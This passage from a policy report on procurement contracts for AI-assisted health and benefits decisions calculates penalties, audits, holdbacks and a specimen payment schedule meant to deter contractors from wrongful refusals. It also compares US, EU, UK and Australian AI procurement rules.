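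Random audits reduce the penalty sharply. If independent doctors re-examine 20 per cent of refusals and catch 90 per cent of the errors in them, they find 18 of every 100 wrongful refusals. Some of those patients would have won a challenge anyway, so audits and challenges together find about 25 of every 100, and the penalty falls to about $2,300.

| How errors come to light | q | Penalty needed | Audit cost per refusal, at $30 an audit |
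|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of wrongly refused patients challenge | 0.02 | $36,750 | None |
| 10% challenge | 0.08 | $8,625 | None |
| 10% challenge, and doctors audit 20% of refusals | 0.25 | $2,300 | $6 |
| 10% challenge, and doctors audit 50% | 0.49 | $770 | $15 |
| 10% challenge, and doctors audit every refusal | 0.91 | $76 | $30 |

Auditing the first fifth of refusals cuts the penalty by about $6,300, while increasing audits from half of refusals to all of them cuts it by less than $700. Without audits, a contract would need penalties so large that a court might refuse to enforce them as disproportionate.

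Even the $2,300 penalty is a minimum, because it deters only refusals that the firm knows are wrong, and most real cases are doubtful. If a refusal has an even chance of being wrong, the firm earns $750 when it is right and breaks even when it is wrong, so it still gains $375 on average by refusing. To deter refusals that have a probability p of being wrong, the purchaser has to replace q in the formula with p × q. This raises the penalty to about $5,400 when p is 50% and $14,500 when p is 20%.

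A firm that merely breaks even on wrongful refusals also has no reason to spend money on avoiding them. If each one costs a patient $1,000, as in the earlier benefits example, the firm should lose an average of $1,000 on each, and the penalty has to be:

P = (f × (1 − q) + $1,000) ÷ q

With the 20 per cent audit, that comes to about $6,400.

Instead of imposing large penalties on a few unlucky cases, the purchaser can apply the audited error rate to every refusal, as British officials did with some job claims in the Work Programme. Say a firm refuses 3,000 requests a year, and the doctors audit 600 of them and find 54 errors, or 9 per cent. Since the doctors catch only nine errors in ten, the true rate is probably about 10 per cent, and the purchaser takes back 300 fees, or $225,000. On average this removes the same gain as the break-even penalty. Chance could move the estimate by about two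 percentage points either way, or roughly $50,000, so the method suits large contracts better than small ones.

### Paying the same for either answer

In the formula, f is the extra pay the firm gets for refusing a request rather than approving it, and the purchaser can set it to zero. If the firm receives 10,000 requests a year and refuses 3,000, its share of savings comes to $2.25 million. The purchaser could pay the same total by giving the firm $225 per decision, whether it approves or refuses. The penalty needed to make a wrongful refusal cost the firm $1,000 on average would then fall from $6,400 to about $4,100.

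Equal pay, like any fee per case, still rewards whichever answer is quicker. The firm might let software approve borderline requests to save a doctor's time, or return requests as "incomplete" and collect the fee. The purchaser can prevent the second by paying only for an approval or a reasoned refusal, and by counting a returned request as a refusal if nobody resubmits it within 30 days. The first matters more, because a firm on equal pay earns nothing extra for spotting unnecessary treatment and so needs another reason to look for it.

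A purchaser that wants to keep paying the firm a share of savings could cap the number of refusals it pays for. If the cap is 2,500 a year, a firm that has reached it earns nothing by adjusting its software to produce another 500. But the firm will fill its quota by refusing the most expensive treatments, and once it reaches the cap it has no reason to look for real waste. The cap also has to be close to the number of requests that deserve refusal. If that number is only 1,500, a cap of 2,500 lets the firm be paid for 1,000 wrongful refusals.

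A cap on the number of cases each reviewer handles addresses rushed work, but a firm can evade the cap by listing reviewers who do little reviewing.

### Making accuracy a condition of payment

WISeR's quality adjustment puts at most 10 per cent of a company's fees at risk. A much stronger term would withhold all of a month's fees unless audited accuracy reached, say, 95 per cent.

The purchaser has to score refusals and approvals separately, because easy approvals can keep overall accuracy high even when many refusals are wrong. If a firm correctly approves 700 requests and refuses another 300, 60 of them wrongly, its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, although one in five of its refusals is wrong.

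An all-or-nothing threshold also penalises firms for bad luck. With a sample of 100 decisions, a firm whose true accuracy is 96 per cent would score below 95 per cent about a fifth of the time and lose a month's pay. A firm whose true accuracy is 93 per cent would pass nearly three times in ten. It is fairer to deduct money for each error and keep the threshold for clear failure, such as two bad quarters in a row.

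Firms can also game the audit. A contractor that knows which cases the auditors will read can handle those more carefully, so the purchaser should choose the sample after the decision letters have gone out. It should draw the sample from its own log of requests received, since a contractor's list of refusals may leave out requests it recorded as withdrawn.

The auditors have to decide each case from scratch and contact the patient if evidence is missing, instead of only checking procedure, as HMRC did with Concentrix. They should also be independent of any savings target of the purchaser's.

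### Paying someone else for reviews and appeals

If the purchaser pays a separate organisation to review every proposed refusal, the contractor no longer saves money by rushing the review. Errors are also more likely to be found. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong refusals before they take effect, and audits and challenges catch the same share of the rest as before, q rises to about 0.70 and the break-even penalty on a $750 fee falls from $2,300 to about $320. Reviewing 3,000 refusals at $30 each would cost $90,000 and would prevent many patients from losing their treatment.

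The contractor could respond by proposing to refuse every doubtful request and leaving the reviewers to sort them out. Charging it for each overturned proposal removes that incentive. A flat fee per review also rewards the reviewing organisation for speed. Planted test cases would show whether its staff still read the files.

Paying reviewers by the hour would reduce the pressure to rush, but the White House order of April 2026 makes this harder for US agencies. Officials must justify an hourly contract in writing, and in most agencies the agency head must approve one worth more than $10 million. The preferred kinds include contracts that tie profit to performance, which the order says encourage firms to "control costs and expeditiously meet deliverables to maximize profits". An agency could therefore find it easier to pay a contractor for results than to pay independent reviewers by the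 hour.

Funding appeals has a similar effect. If an advice service raised the share of wrongly refused patients who challenge from 10 to 40 per cent, q would rise from 0.25 to 0.44 even without independent reviewers, and the break-even penalty would fall to about $950. A contractor might then concede to the patients who have an adviser and contest the rest, so the contract should count each concession as a reversal.

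The contractor should pay only for the appeals it loses. If it paid for every appeal, it would gain by discouraging people from appealing, whether their cases were weak or strong.

### Holding money back

Clawback requires the contractor to return money it has already been paid, and HMRC's settlement with Concentrix showed how hard that can be to enforce. A purchaser that waits to pay until the period for challenges has ended can deduct what it is owed from the payment.

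Delayed payment costs the contractor interest. On a contract worth $2.25 million a year, a six-month wait leaves $1.125 million outstanding. At 10 per cent interest, that costs $112,500 a year, or 5 per cent of the contractor's pay. A large company could absorb this, but a small one might hire fewer reviewers to save cash, which would defeat the purpose of the delay. Holding back only a fifth of each payment cuts the interest to 1 per cent of pay. The contractor could still push appeals past the six months by sending files late, so the purchaser should hold the money for any case under appeal until the appeal is decided.

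A performance bond protects the purchaser when the contractor runs out of money or abandons the contract. A bank or insurer promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the contractor fails to meet its obligations, then usually recovers the money from the contractor. The bond does little about everyday errors, because the purchaser will rarely claim on it until the contract is collapsing. The issuer may also dispute whether the contractor has failed to meet its obligations.

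Liability insurance can compensate patients even if the contractor is insolvent, but it also protects the contractor from the consequences of its mistakes. If an insurer covered the $2,300 penalties, the contractor would pay only its premium, which might not rise for a year or more. A sensible contract would require insurance for harm to patients and forbid the contractor from insuring against the penalties.

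Governments already write insurance into technology contracts. Australia's model clauses on cyber risk include detailed insurance terms. According to AGS, the government's legal service, which helped draft the clauses, they come with a guide to deciding when a seller needs cover. Insurers of AI claims decisions would have much less experience to price from, so early premiums would be a poor measure of how safe a system was.

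### Publishing the results

Publishing performance figures costs little and can make the other terms work better. Patients are more likely to challenge a refusal if they know that others have won, as Concentrix's claimants did in 2016, and future purchasers can use the figures to check a bidder's record. The figures should cover requests, refusals, challenges, reversals, audited errors and waiting times for each type of treatment.

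A contractor could lower its published refusal rate by returning requests as incomplete, or lower its reversal rate by conceding cases before a hearing. Publishing the number of requests that were never approved would expose the first tactic. An audited error rate is harder to manipulate, but it may get less attention than a simple percentage of appeals won.

### What stronger terms cost

Strict terms also cost careful contractors money, because appeals and audits sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1 per cent of correct refusals, a penalty of $8,625 plus the lost fee costs the firm an average of $94 per correct refusal. With a penalty of $2,300 plus the lost fee, the average is about $30. Bidders will add these losses to their prices, plus a margin for the risk of a bad year. More frequent audits with smaller penalties should therefore bring lower bids than rare audits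 with large ones.

Safety terms do not always raise prices, as the Rome utility Acea found, but suppliers may resist them. A buyer with only two or three possible suppliers is less able to insist on them, especially if small firms cannot afford a bond or a long wait for payment.

Excessive approval is the other main cost. If the contractor earns the same for either answer and is penalized only for wrongful refusals, its safest course is to approve everything. If 200 of 1,000 requests for $5,000 treatments should be refused, the purchaser would spend $1 million on treatments that should not have been approved.

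The remedy is to charge the firm for wrong approvals too. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the firm $1,000 on average and a wrong approval costs it $500. If a refusal has a probability p of being wrong, its expected cost is $1,000 × p, while the expected cost of approving the same request is $500 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one third, so the firm will refuse only if it is more than two-thirds sure that refusing is right. A purchaser that wanted the firm to be more cautious about refusing could lower the charge for wrong approvals to $250, and the firm would then refuse only if it was more than 80 per cent sure.

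Nobody appeals against an approval, so detecting wrongful ones depends almost entirely on audits. If audits find 18 per cent of them, the firm must pay about $2,780 for each one found for its average loss to be $500 per wrongful approval. That may be more than the charge needed for a wrongful refusal, although the purchaser considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad.

### What current rules require

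*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, sets the main rules for US agencies that buy AI. Russell Vought issued it as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to contracts for which agencies invited bids from the end of September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts.

An agency's contract terms must let it test an AI system regularly, for example every quarter, with data that the vendor cannot see. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to do so. These tests would support the audits and planted cases that a penalty depends on.

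The safeguards come from a companion OMB memorandum, M-25-21, and agencies must write them into their contracts. The memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for decisions on benefits or for controlling health-insurance costs. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI.

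An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver each year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer approves them, although a scheme like WISeR, which covers six states over six years, would be hard to describe as limited.

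Neither memorandum sets a price for failure. M-25-22 encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts and to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one performs worse. It also tells agencies to consider carefully whether their metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes". An agency whose desired outcome is lower spending could follow this good advice and still pay for refusals.

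A newer clause covering large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts and can use the clause before making a formal regulation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and safety and can suspend use of the model at any time. GSA's June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

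The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

A system that decides 5,000 requests a day would make 35,000 decisions in the seven days before the notice was due. The clause also generally does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. A firm that sells decisions rather than software might therefore fall outside it, unless the contracting officer says otherwise. A scoring algorithm like EviCore's might also fall outside it if it contains no language model. M-25-22 has a similar gap because it excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use but the contract does not require.

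Under the GSA clause, if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor can owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the order. On a $2.25 million order, that is at most $562,500. The payment would compensate the agency for changing systems, not the people the system wrongly refused. A contractor that makes many errors without losing its contract would owe nothing.

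Another memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires language-model contracts to include terms on its principles and gives agency staff a way to report outputs that violate them. Its reporting rule does not give claimants a similar way to report, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Public buyers in Europe can use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). These are relevant to a benefits agency because the EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch counts 14 core obligations in the clauses, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The clauses are optional, and purchasers have to write the payment terms elsewhere in the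 contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the accompanying commentary for giving buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the wider contract. That step matters most for a purchaser worried about incentives, because the same contract could require human oversight and pay the supplier a commission on refused claims.

Australia published its AI model clauses in March 2025. They cover systems built for the government and also sellers that use AI to provide a service, which the GSA clause may not cover. AGS's *Legal update no327* recommends the clauses as a resource for buyers of automated decision-making tools.

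The clauses are not mandatory (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025, *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*). The Digital Transformation Agency tells buyers in its contract template to assess the risks and select or add clauses to match. One clause requires suppliers to monitor their own supply chains, but Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* warns that they may not yet be able to show they have done so in a form an auditor could check. The government plans to issue more AI clauses, according to the law firm Maddocks.

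The UK's Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to set and publish at least three key performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million, then publish an assessment of the supplier at least once a year. The Act does not specify what the indicators should measure, so a benefits agency could choose calls answered, cases closed and money saved. It also exempts some social services contracts, which may include benefits work. A supplier with a record of poor performance can lose the chance to bid for later contracts, so poor results on the indicators can reduce its future income.

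| Rule | Binding? | Safeguards it requires | Money it attaches to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Yes, with waivers | Human oversight, testing, and appeals where appropriate | None; performance pay encouraged |
| GSA clause | Yes, in contracts that include it | Government testing and notice of weaker guardrails | Removal costs after termination, up to 25% of the order |
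| EU model clauses | No | Human oversight, risk management and documentation | None |
| UK Procurement Act | Yes, for most contracts above £5 million | None; the buyer chooses the indicators | None directly, but poor performance can cost future work |
| Australian model clauses | No | Those the buyer selects | None unless the buyer adds it |

A purchaser could add penalties, holdbacks and equal pay under any of these rules, but none of them obliges it to.

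### A specimen payment schedule

This example is for the hypothetical contract covering 10,000 requests a year for $5,000 treatments. Its terms are meant to make the firm lose an average of $1,000 for each wrongful refusal it proposes and $500 for each wrong approval. The amounts are based on the assumptions that independent reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong refusals, and that audits and challenges find the same shares of the remaining errors as before.

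| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Basic pay | $225 for each approval or reasoned refusal, with no share of savings |
| Late decisions | The fee falls by $10 a day after the deadline, but the clock stops for up to 30 days while the firm waits for evidence it has a stated reason to request |
| Independent review | The purchaser pays another organisation $30 to review each proposed refusal before it takes effect |
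| Random audit | Doctors independent of both firms decide 20% of refusals and 20% of approvals afresh |
| Wrong refusal | The firm loses $1,430, including its fee, whenever a reviewer, auditor or appeal finds one |
| Wrong approval | The firm loses $2,780, including its fee, whenever an auditor finds one |
| Unapproved changes | The firm earns nothing for decisions made after it changes the model or its thresholds without permission |
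| Holdback | The purchaser keeps 20% of pay for six months, or until any appeal in the case ends |
| Clear failure | The purchaser stops sending new requests if more than 15% of audited refusals are wrong for two quarters in a row |
| Publication | The purchaser publishes audited errors, challenges, reversals and waiting times every quarter |

The table shows how the schedule would change the expected yearly income of two firms. Each correctly refuses 2,400 requests and makes no wrong approvals, but the careful firm also proposes 150 wrongful refusals and the careless firm proposes 600. The figures leave out the firms' own costs and any deductions for lateness.

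| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% share of savings, with clawback and no audits | $1.90 million | $2.21 million |
| Specimen schedule | $2.10 million | $1.65 million |

A firm paid a share of savings earns an extra $310,000 by being careless. Under the schedule, carelessness would cost it $450,000, so a careful firm could spend up to $45 more on each request and still earn more than a careless one. The purchaser would pay up to $90,000 for reviews and $60,000 for audits.

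These results depend heavily on how many wrong refusals the reviewers catch. If they caught only 30 per cent, each wrong refusal would cost a firm about $675 on average instead of $1,000, and the careful firm's advantage would shrink to about $300,000. The purchaser would have to use planted cases to measure the catch rate every year and reset the $1,430 charge to match.
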